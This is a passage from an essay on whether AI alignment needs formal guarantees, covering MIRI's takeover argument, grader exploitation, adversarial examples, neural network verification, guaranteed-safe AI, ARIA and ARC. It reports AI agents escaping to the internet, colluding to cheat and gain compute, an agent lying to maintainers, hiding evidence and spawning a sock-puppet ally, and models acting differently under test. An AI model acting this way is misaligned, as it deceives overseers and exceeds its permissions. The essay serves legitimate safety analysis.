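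The procedure is much too slow to use, and the proofs cover what happens eventually without giving a useful limit on how long it takes. But unlike relative reachability and utility indifference, the work is a formal solution, because it gives a precise condition for reasoning well under logical uncertainty and proves that a program can meet it.

Large language models now do research-level mathematics without using any of this. They learned from mathematical writing and from rewards for correct answers, and they can often judge which statements are probably true and which approaches to a proof are worth trying. A program can check a proof line by line, so a bad guess only wastes computing time. Coding agents lack this advantage, because no program can check whether an agent has left alone everything its user cares about.

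Nobody has proved that a language model's confidence in unproved statements is as hard to exploit as a logical inductor's prices. As Taylor pointed out, researchers can have a model that is good at mathematics and still be as confused as before about how to reason under uncertainty.

| Problem | Formal work | Trained systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Works in gridworlds | Leave most things alone, but still do damage on harmless tasks | Open |
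| Corrigibility | No proposal met all the 2015 conditions | Usually stop when told | Partly sidestepped in performance; formally open |
| Logical uncertainty | Logical induction, for an idealised reasoner | Do useful mathematics without it | Solved formally; sidestepped in performance |

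## Does alignment need guarantees where language and vision did not?

In the October 2026 shutdown tests, the best models almost always stopped when they could confirm that the request was genuine. That reliability would be excellent for a parser. MIRI's researchers think it is not enough for powerful AI, because a low failure rate in tests is little evidence about the failures they fear most.

### The case for theory

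Soares made much of MIRI's case in *MIRI's Approach*, a blog post from 2015, and he and Yudkowsky have added to it since. In outline, it goes like this:

1. An AI system powerful enough to transform the world must be good at long-term planning, which means predicting the results of its actions and finding ways round obstacles.
2. If developers carry on as they are, this ability will develop inside trained networks, where nobody understands how it works.
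3. Training selects for systems that get good results, and a system with any of a great many goals could get good results in training.
4. The system will therefore probably have goals that its developers didn't intend.
5. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a powerful enough system will take control from people, who won't be able to take it back.
6. Tests on weaker or confined systems can't rule this out, so developers need to understand why a system will behave well before they run it.

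Soares doesn't believe that designers need a theory of good reasoning to make a machine reason well. He has said he would be much less worried if they did, because then nobody could build a very capable system without understanding it. The success of language models, which is an example of step 2, therefore doesn't refute him.

The fourth step is weaker. Many goals are compatible with good results in training, but it doesn't follow that training is equally likely to produce each of them. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a conversation from late 2021, the two agree that long-term planning is what makes advanced AI dangerous, but Shah sees a real chance that the planning will serve good enough goals without much special effort. Language models are some evidence for his view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025)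 rates most current models as "pretty well aligned" and would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, though it would be a close call. But evhub remains very worried about future models, and most of the reasons people give for such worry concern what changes as systems become more powerful.

### The first critical try

Parsing researchers could learn by trial and error because a failed parser did little harm. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that alignment researchers won't be able to do this once AI systems are so capable that a misaligned one could kill everyone. In his view, alignment methods have to work the first time anyone runs a system at that level, which he calls the "first critical try". He doesn't think the problem is unsolvable, and he expects that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

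Weaker systems can't fully stand in for the dangerous one. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system really could go rogue and succeed. Developers can check its behaviour in safe situations, but they need good behaviour there to carry over to the dangerous ones. Soares has compared this to testing a future dictator by putting him in charge of a town. He may behave perfectly while the townspeople can still throw him out, but his behaviour then is a poor guide to what he will do once he commands the army.

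In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the critical try, but accuses Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand. He argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study them. Developers also train their systems continuously as the systems become more capable, so he sees no reason to expect a single leap from harmless to lethal. He worries more that companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

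The summer of 2026 gave some support to both halves of Christiano's view. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, reports that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI and reach the internet in May, and were hacking other companies by July. It also describes groups of agents working together to cheat on tasks and get computing resources. So serious failures did come before a fatal one, and outside researchers were able to investigate them. But OpenAI said little until the end of July, and the public learned only in August that things had been much worse than its first announcements implied, which delayed what others could learn from the failures.

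### A small chance, many times

A different argument needs no malice and no sudden leap, only a lot of decisions. If each of N decisions has a probability p of going wrong, and the failures are independent, then the chance that none goes wrong is:

(1 − p)^N

Suppose p is 0.0001, so that the system gets 99.99% of its decisions right, and N is 100,000. Then the chance of no failure is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. On average ten decisions will go wrong, which is acceptable in translation but not if one failure is enough to end civilisation. For a 99% chance of no failure in 100,000 decisions, p would have to be about 1 in 10 million.

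The arithmetic is right, but it relies on two assumptions that are probably false. One is that every failure is catastrophic. The agent that emptied a user's file did real damage, but the user could carry on, and the developer could fix the fault before the next 100,000 decisions. The other is that the failures are independent, as if the system rolled a fresh set of dice each time. Copies of one model share the same parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The result depends heavily on both assumptions, even with p and N unchanged:

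| Assumption | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent, and every one is catastrophic | 0.0045% |
| Failures come in batches of ten, and every batch is catastrophic | 37% |
| Failures are independent, and 1 in 1,000 is catastrophic | 99% |
| There is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw that ruins every decision, and otherwise nothing goes wrong | 99.99% |

The last row describes the event that MIRI fears, in which every copy of a system turns out to be bad at once, even though it looks the most reassuring. Correlated failures are rarer but larger. They also undermine a common remedy, having a second AI system check the first. A checker that misses 1% of failures at random cuts the failure rate by a factor of 100, but one trained in much the same way as the first system may miss exactly the failures that system makes.

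This helps explain why proof appealed to Yudkowsky. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes a 2005 message in which he observes that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, provided that the axioms are consistent. Cyc's arguments, by contrast, grew less reliable as they got longer. Yudkowsky wanted a self-modifying AI system to prove each change to its program correct, so that errors would not build up over thousands of changes.

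### Searching for mistakes in the score

A strong optimiser, meaning a system that searches hard for whatever gets the highest score, will find the cases where the score is wrong, so its failures are not random either. *MIRI's Approach* imagines a box that displays questions about pictures, accepts answers and gives a score. Programmers already know how to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would get very high scores from the box. But if the box is breakable, the program's best plan is probably to open it up and make it show the maximum score forever.

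The effect doesn't require a clever plan. Suppose a grader judges 9,999 out of 10,000 plans correctly and mistakes the remaining one, which is harmful, for the best plan it has ever seen. A system thinks up plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score:

| Plans considered | Chance that the system carries out a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

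The grader is 99.99% accurate in every row, and only the amount of searching changes. A developer who measured its accuracy on typical plans would therefore learn very little about what a powerful system will do with it.

Developers often meet mild versions of this. One trained a language model to write text that would lead a second model to answer "yes" rather than "no" to questions about it. The second model was slightly more likely to answer "yes" if the text already contained the word. The first model therefore became a little more agreeable, then began its sentences with "yes", and eventually wrote nothing else.

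Anyone can spot a page full of "yes", and developers have ways to prevent it, such as penalising a model for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Christiano's answer is more general. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people would probably not be happy to have an arbitrarily smart system maximise any reward as hard as it can. He hopes instead to use a grader that becomes smarter along with the system it grades. This seems the right approach to me, but it means the problem can't be solved just once, because the grader has to stay ahead of the system as both improve.

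### Cats that fool the classifier

In machine learning, too, a system can be accurate on average and still fail in the worst case. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples.

CIFAR-10 is a standard test of this. It consists of tiny photographs of ten kinds of thing, including cats, and the best classifiers label more than 99% of its ordinary test pictures correctly. In the harder version, an attacker may alter every colour value in a picture by up to about 3% of its range, and a classifier gets credit for a picture only if it withstands the attack. Aleksander Madry and colleagues published an influential method for training sturdier classifiers in 2017. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues set a record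 by using far more computing power and artificially generated pictures:

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A typical classifier, trained only for accuracy | 95% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87% | 44% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 94% | 74% |

Another group raised the last figure to 75% the same year. So after more than ten years of work on one of the easiest tests in computer vision, the most robust classifiers still failed on a quarter of the pictures and were less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers on unaltered ones.

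The comparison makes the machines look somewhat worse than they are. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would score only about 90% under attack, because some of the altered pictures no longer look like what they are supposed to show. Neural networks also often get the answer right when researchers add random noise to a picture or remove parts of the network at random. Hardly anyone attacks ordinary photographs, so engineers could ignore the problem and still build useful products.

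Alignment differs here because the attacker doesn't have to be a person. A learned grader is a classifier that sorts plans into good and bad, and the system in training searches for plans the grader will rate as good. Classifiers' poor record under attack is therefore better evidence of how reliable such a grader will be than their excellent record on ordinary pictures. That record doesn't prove the grader will fail, since the system may search much less hard than a deliberate attacker.

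### Plans nobody can check

Training worked for grammar partly because people could recognise a right answer, but they may not be able to recognise a good plan. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligent system designs molecular machinery and outputs megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms. No human could check what all the instructions were supposed to do, so annotators couldn't label the plan "good" or "bad". If they guessed, training would reward plans that merely look good. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton made the point at the November 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto by likening people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

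Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that checking is much easier than creating in almost every field of research and development. Many people who could not have designed the first jet engine can tell whether one works. Shah adds that unless a plan is quite complicated, the people carrying it out will notice that it would end terribly and can refuse.

Christiano's rule is true of many things people want to know about a plan, but perhaps not of whether it is safe. In the travelling salesman problem, anyone can check a claim to have found a tour of 49 cities shorter than 13,000 miles by adding up the distances. But checking a claim that no shorter tour exists may be about as hard as solving the problem. The claim that an engine produces thrust is like the first claim, because a test run settles it. The claim that a plan has no harmful consequences that its author has hidden is like the second, because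 the checker has to rule out everything that could be wrong.

But checkers can reject any plan they can't follow, ask for plans in small steps, or ask other AI systems to find faults. These measures make the system less useful, and a competitor might skip them.

### Good behaviour under observation

A cat classifier doesn't behave differently during a test, because it has no stake in the result. In one of his Hinton Lectures, Christiano warned that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, even a perfect score may show only that a system can recognise a test.

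Ordinary software can do this too. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Repeating the test would not have exposed this. Researchers had discovered the pollution by measuring it on the road. This method works for cars because they can still be recalled after a few months of harmful exhaust. A developer can't find out in the same way whether an AI system would seize power if it had the chance.

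Yudkowsky expects this kind of deception to conceal other alignment problems until it is too late to fix them. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception itself in advance, in weaker systems. If they fail to solve it, he argues, they are doomed whatever other problems it hides, and if they succeed, they can then study those problems. He also doubts that systems will hide their abilities until they are ready to strike, because training constantly rewards impressive results and so weeds out any system that holds back.

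That last point is good, but it concerns hidden abilities. Training puts much less pressure on hidden intentions, because a system that means to misbehave later can do impressive work in the meantime. Christiano wrote in the same essay that, beyond some level of ability, systems with a very wide range of motives would behave well in training to preserve their influence. His reply therefore depends heavily on solving this one problem early.

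### Would a proof be enough?

Few of the pessimists ask for certainty. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that when he calls alignment hard, he doesn't mean that it is hard to prove a system safe. He would accept a system that could do some enormous feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he wants good reason to believe that it meets even that standard.

Nine years earlier, MIRI had warned against relying on the word "provable". Its example was an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. He proved that breaking it was as hard as finding the factors of a very large number, and people called it "provably secure". But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting the right message. Rabin's definition of security didn't cover this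 attack. Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2007 a team published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of its security, and two years later others showed that it was easy to break.

These doubts are even stronger for AI. Nobody can be sure that a formal definition of good behaviour includes everything people care about, and MIRI thought such a definition would be much harder to write than one for encryption, because it involves a lot of philosophy. Still, MIRI summed up by saying that an AI system with a proof might work and one without a proof "definitely won't work". Only the first of these claims follows from its examples.

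Soares puts more emphasis on understanding than on proof. In *MIRI's Approach*, he writes that extensive testing is "essential, but not sufficient", and he asks readers to imagine programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program, even with that much computing power. It would have to identify diamond in its model of the world, and still identify it after the model changes to show that atoms are made of smaller particles. He hoped that working on such puzzles would supply missing concepts, as Andrey Kolmogorov's work did for probability after centuries of paradoxes. Engineers use probability theory to see when a method will fail, even though they don't use it to prove most of their programs correct.

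Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, rejects complete alignment as a goal. He argues that a robot waiter or nursing home attendant would be useless unless it could cope with the unexpected and make and change its own plans. But a machine that can do this can also deceive and disobey. In his view, the best anyone can hope for is behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, and people should expect no more from AI than from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

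This is a reasonable standard for a robot waiter. It works for people and dogs because one that behaves badly can usually do only limited harm, and others can step in. But Minai himself points out that advanced AI could out-think people, and that what it learns over a long life could erase the good behaviour it started with. MIRI would object to "almost always" for a system like that, because its argument is about the exceptions.

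A guarantee can allow for some failures. Even a well-supported claim that the chance of disaster is below 50% would be a guarantee, though the remaining risk would be frightening. For most of what AI systems do, good performance and the chance to correct mistakes are enough, as they were for translation. People need stronger assurance when a system could take actions they couldn't reverse, especially if it has a reason to behave differently once it can take them. Good average performance can't provide that assurance, and it is an open question whether anything else can.

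### Will anyone know in time?

In 2016 Christiano suggested to Yudkowsky that they could at least agree that which alignment problems learning would solve was an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) worried that nobody could settle it before the "mission-critical stage", because both of them could keep their opinions whatever simple learning systems did. If the systems behaved strangely, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix it. If they learned a concept perfectly, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems were too much like the training problems.

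Christiano pointed out that hand-coding had historically done poorly against learning, and thought it natural to find out whether learning could handle everything before solving particular problems by hand. Yudkowsky was willing to try both at once, but he suspected that the two also disagreed about how likely people were to die if they used a system whose workings they didn't understand.

Ten years later, the debate is roughly where he predicted it would be. Language models have learned human concepts far better than the simple systems of 2016 did, and they behave well most of the time. Optimists count this as evidence for their view. Pessimists reply that all of this evidence comes from situations in which a model could not have taken over.

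Christiano has become much more worried. He had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), but by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. Field reports that at the Hinton Lectures in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

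He helped invent training models on people's ratings of their answers, and part of his warning was about the method's limits. It rewards a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as helping. He described an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that the UK AI Security Institute had given a challenge earlier in the year. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, and when the software's maintainers obstructed it, it lied to them, hid evidence and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and took its side.

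Days later, in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, and the chance of superintelligence within that year at perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down. He was influenced by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

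These are one person's estimates, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. They also don't mean that he has adopted MIRI's view that alignment needs a theory. In the interview, he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hoped AI systems would work out a solution along the way. But in 2022 he had answered Yudkowsky that researchers would learn from experiments and failures before the critical try. Learning this way takes time, and he now wants developers to stop training bigger models until they have a reliable way to slow down.

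## What could be proved about a learned system?

People can settle some questions about a neural network without waiting to see how it behaves. A trained network is an exact formula, even if nobody can read it, so mathematicians can prove things about it. They most often try to prove local robustness, which means that no small change to one particular picture changes the network's label for it. If x is the picture, stored as a list of colour values, and ε is the largest change allowed to each value, the property is:

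For every picture x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, label(x′) = label(x)

A proof of this rules out every adversarial example within that distance of the picture, including those no attacker has thought of. Nobody has to define a cat to state the property, because it compares a picture only with altered copies of itself. For the same reason, the proof can't show that the original label was right.

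### A proof by hand

A toy network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are the brightness of two points, and three units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network outputs "cat" if the score is above 0. For a picture with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the output is "cat". We want to know whether it stays "cat" when each brightness can change by up to 0.1.

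The simplest method passes ranges through the network, one layer at a time:

- x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5.
- h₁ is between 0.7 and 1.1.
- x₁ − x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.3.
- The score is between 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1 and 1.1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.6.

The range includes negative scores, so this proves nothing. But the method was too pessimistic. It combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.6, and no picture has both. Better verifiers carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, and split the problem into cases when a unit might or might not be 0:

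- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.2.

The score is above 0 in both cases, so the network is robust at this picture. If each brightness could change by 0.2, the property would be false, and a verifier could return the counterexample x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, whose score is −0.1.

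Each unit that might or might not be 0 can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. Verifiers skip most cases by finding bounds that cover many at once, but they can't always do so. One standard test for verifiers uses logic puzzles from an NP-hard class, rewritten as small networks. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

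### What verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest in which 13 programs tried to prove or refute properties of networks within a time limit. The smallest network had about 100 parameters and the largest had 138 million. Some examples:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
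| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten rules about the turns it advises |
| Vision transformers, built somewhat like language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Recognising objects indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same label if the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture |

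The winner, a program called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. The success rate on networks in general would likely be lower, because researchers pick problems that are roughly within reach. For instance, the team that supplied the vision transformers gave them only two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify. The biggest language models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16.

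Networks that are easy to prove things about also tend to be less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the test with tiny photographs, the best classifier in the previous section labelled 94% of ordinary pictures correctly and withstood attack on 74% when each colour value could change by up to about 3%. For changes of the same size, one of the contest's networks, trained to make proofs possible, labels 57% of ordinary pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that it is both correct and robust on 35%. The 74% and the 35% aren't quite comparable, because a better attack could lower the 74%, but no attack can lower the 35% if the proofs are sound.

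That last condition matters because verifiers are programs and have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round the numbers when they run it. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output proofs that another program can check. For now, users mostly have to trust the verifier, including the second-place one, which its makers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

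### A model, a specification and a verifier

Local robustness is a fact about a network's output, but people worry more about what an AI system does to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed to prove things about that too. Their approach has these parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
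- A verifier produces a proof, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

They point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and argue that equally dangerous AI systems should too. Above some level of risk, they would require developers to show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it.

Suppose a learned planner steers a robot round a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. According to the world model, the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second, and people walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second. The robot therefore needs at most 1 second and 1 metre to stop, and a person can come 1.5 metres closer in that time. A small safety program that brakes whenever somebody comes within 2.5 metres meets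 the specification. The proof is about the safety program, so it holds whatever the planner does, and nobody has to understand the planner.

The main objection is that the proof covers only the model, and the real warehouse may differ from it. On a wet floor, the brakes might work only half as well. The robot would then need 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. A person could walk 3 metres towards it in that time, so it would have to start braking at 5 metres. If it started at 2.5 metres, it could hit someone even though every step of the proof was correct.

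The designer can add wet floors to the model, but people also run, step out from behind shelves and fall off ladders. Dust covers sensors, and loads slide off when a robot brakes hard. A designer can always think of one more reason the brakes might not prevent an accident. This is the qualification problem, which McCarthy and Hayes ran into in their telephone call example.

A specification that only forbids hitting people has a similar gap, because a robot that meets it can still block a fire exit. Relative reachability was an attempt to avoid having to list every such harm. For an AI system that advises millions of people, the world model would also have to describe how those people respond to the advice, and nobody has such a model.

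Supporters of the approach can answer part of this. A safety proof requires less of a model than McCarthy and Hayes's proof did. They needed the call to succeed, so any obstacle they left out could ruin the plan. The robot's designer only needs to prevent one kind of event, and can assume the worst without knowing what might cause it. Suppose the model allows for brakes at half strength and people running at 3 metres per second. The robot then has to start braking at 2 + (2 × 3) = 8 metres. That distance covers wet floors, oil, worn brakes and anything else that at most halves the braking, so the designer doesn't have to list every cause.

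A conservative model has the same drawback as the ranges in the toy network. It is safer but more pessimistic, and a robot that stops whenever anyone is within 8 metres will get little done in a busy warehouse. If the model allowed for everything, nobody could use it to prove anything useful.

Supporters also don't need to claim that harm is impossible. They can claim a limit on its probability:

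P(harm) ≤ P(the model is wrong) + P(harm, given that the model is right)

If the proof limits the last term to 1 in a million but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, the total is still about 1 in 1,000. Lowering the chance that the model is wrong takes evidence about the real warehouse rather than a better proof, so the approach works best where people already know a lot about the system's surroundings.

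### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally led. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme's first part as a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that the most advanced AI could have a real economic impact in business- and safety-critical fields.

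A later part of the programme was meant to develop the machine learning. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a June 2025 call for a single organisation to lead it, with a budget of £18 million. ARIA dropped the call that autumn, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He also expected, judging by the last four or five leading models, that many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would arrive soon anyway.

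Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which ARIA expects to be applied first in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove things about software and hardware in real use. According to ARIA, the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

This aim is narrower than proving things about an AI system's effects on the world, but it is sensible. A chip is a closed system, like the Space Shuttle's thrusters, so the world-model objection is much weaker for chips than for warehouses. Proofs about software have also become far easier to produce since ARIA planned the programme.

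### Proofs that nobody has to read

Until recently, hardly anyone had the resources to prove software correct. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026), the work took about 20 person-years for seL4, the core of a small operating system, and about three for CompCert, a program that translates the language C into machine instructions. Most of that work went into writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check.

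Language models can now do much of this work, and they don't have to be trustworthy to do it. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq has a small checking program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

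A checker also helps people verify claims that something doesn't exist, such as a shorter tour of 49 cities or a way for a program to crash. A formal proof breaks the argument for such a claim into steps that a small program can check one by one.

In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how, in 11 days, Claude wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The same month, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its AI agents had produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the agents also found errors,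 most of them minor, in the published arguments.

Software came next, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), where Claude proves security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Developers had been fuzzing these libraries, which means feeding them huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether they crash. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned the fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test can show only that a program didn't crash on the inputs tried, while the theorem states that it won't crash on any input below a certain size.

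EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that size as 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

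For the inputs they cover, these proofs give guarantees that good performance in tests can't. The guarantees still depend on a model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of chip, which need differently compiled versions of the libraries, and the proofs don't cover those versions. A library could also return the wrong answer without crashing.

### Stating the right theorem

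When proofs are easy to produce, deciding what to prove is the harder job. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The programmer also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input, and a proof checker can't detect that this requirement is missing.

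This happens in practice. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to verify the mathematics behind one of the company's own systems. A mistake in the definitions the proof assumed made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. Claude proved the stronger version, although the weaker one would have been easier. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people review the work. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) warns that newcomers to Lean may trust an AI-written proof just because it compiles. The post recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and checking the finished proofs against them.

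That works well for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reader can check that one line and let the computer check the other 13 million. Lean's community library already contained the statement, so Anthropic could compare its theorem with a version that Claude hadn't written. Nobody can write a comparable formal statement of "this agent does what its user wants".

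An AI system can help to draft a specification, but no small checker can compare the draft with what people meant. If developers reward a model for any program that comes with a valid proof, they should expect it to exploit gaps in the specification, much as a strong optimiser exploits mistakes in a score. Machine-written proofs are therefore most useful for the ordinary software around a learned system, such as a sandbox meant to keep an agent off the internet. Programmers know what they want from a sandbox and can mostly write it down, which is much harder to do for the network inside it.

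### Explanations weaker than proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, is looking for something between testing a network and proving things about it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parameters produce its behaviour. ARC wants mathematical explanations that produce estimates instead of guaranteed bounds.

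Suppose each brightness in the toy network is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, from 0.4 to 0.6 for x₁ and from 0.3 to 0.5 for x₂. One could estimate the network's average score by testing it on many random pictures. ARC would instead estimate it by passing averages through the layers. The inputs average 0.5 and 0.4, so x₁ + x₂ averages 0.9 and x₁ − x₂ averages 0.1, which gives an average score of about 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3.

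The exact answer is 0.296. The estimate is slightly too high because x₁ − x₂ is sometimes negative, and h₂ replaces those negative values with 0. A better estimate would also track how widely each unit's values spread. Neither estimate is a proof, because neither comes with a bound on its error.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for much larger untrained networks with random parameters. Their method tracks averages, spreads and more complicated relations between units. They proved that, for a network with n units in each layer, the method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error, if n is large enough and the number of layers stays fixed. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that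 sampling did.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. A million random tests reveal almost nothing about an event that happens once in 100 million cases. With a similar amount of computation, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) method sometimes estimated probabilities that low to within 30%. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes what ARC hopes such estimates would make possible if they worked for the most advanced models. Developers could detect a model that behaves well on every training example but would turn on them in some rare situation. They could also train the model to lower the estimated probability of a disaster, so that it learned to avoid one that had never come up in training.

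The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still a long way from that. It compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the second step, which is much harder. Training creates complicated relations between units that the present method would miss. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*, the largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

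Deep networks are hard to predict even before training. jamesrahenry's *Predicting a network without running* describes ARC's public contest, with more than $150,000 in prizes, for better estimates on random networks with 32 layers.

The world-model objection also partly applies to ARC's approach. The toy calculation depended on how likely each brightness was, and the method of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues likewise needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Such a description exists for board games and simulations, but not for everything people might ask a language model. ARC hopes to extend its methods to models trained on real-world data but hasn't yet.

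Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and *Returning to ARC* describes its plan as resting on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found explanations eventually, whether for the distribution of prime numbers or the motion of billiard balls. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds behaviour far too complicated for people to explain by hand, so a similar automatic search would have to find the explanations. He gives this second bet a less than even chance.

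He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still considers ARC's plan the best single backup in case other alignment methods stop working, because success would greatly reduce the risk of a takeover. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

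## How much assurance can testing give without proof?

Nobody can prove much about a large language model yet, so developers mainly test it. If a system passes every test, they can easily calculate an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail.

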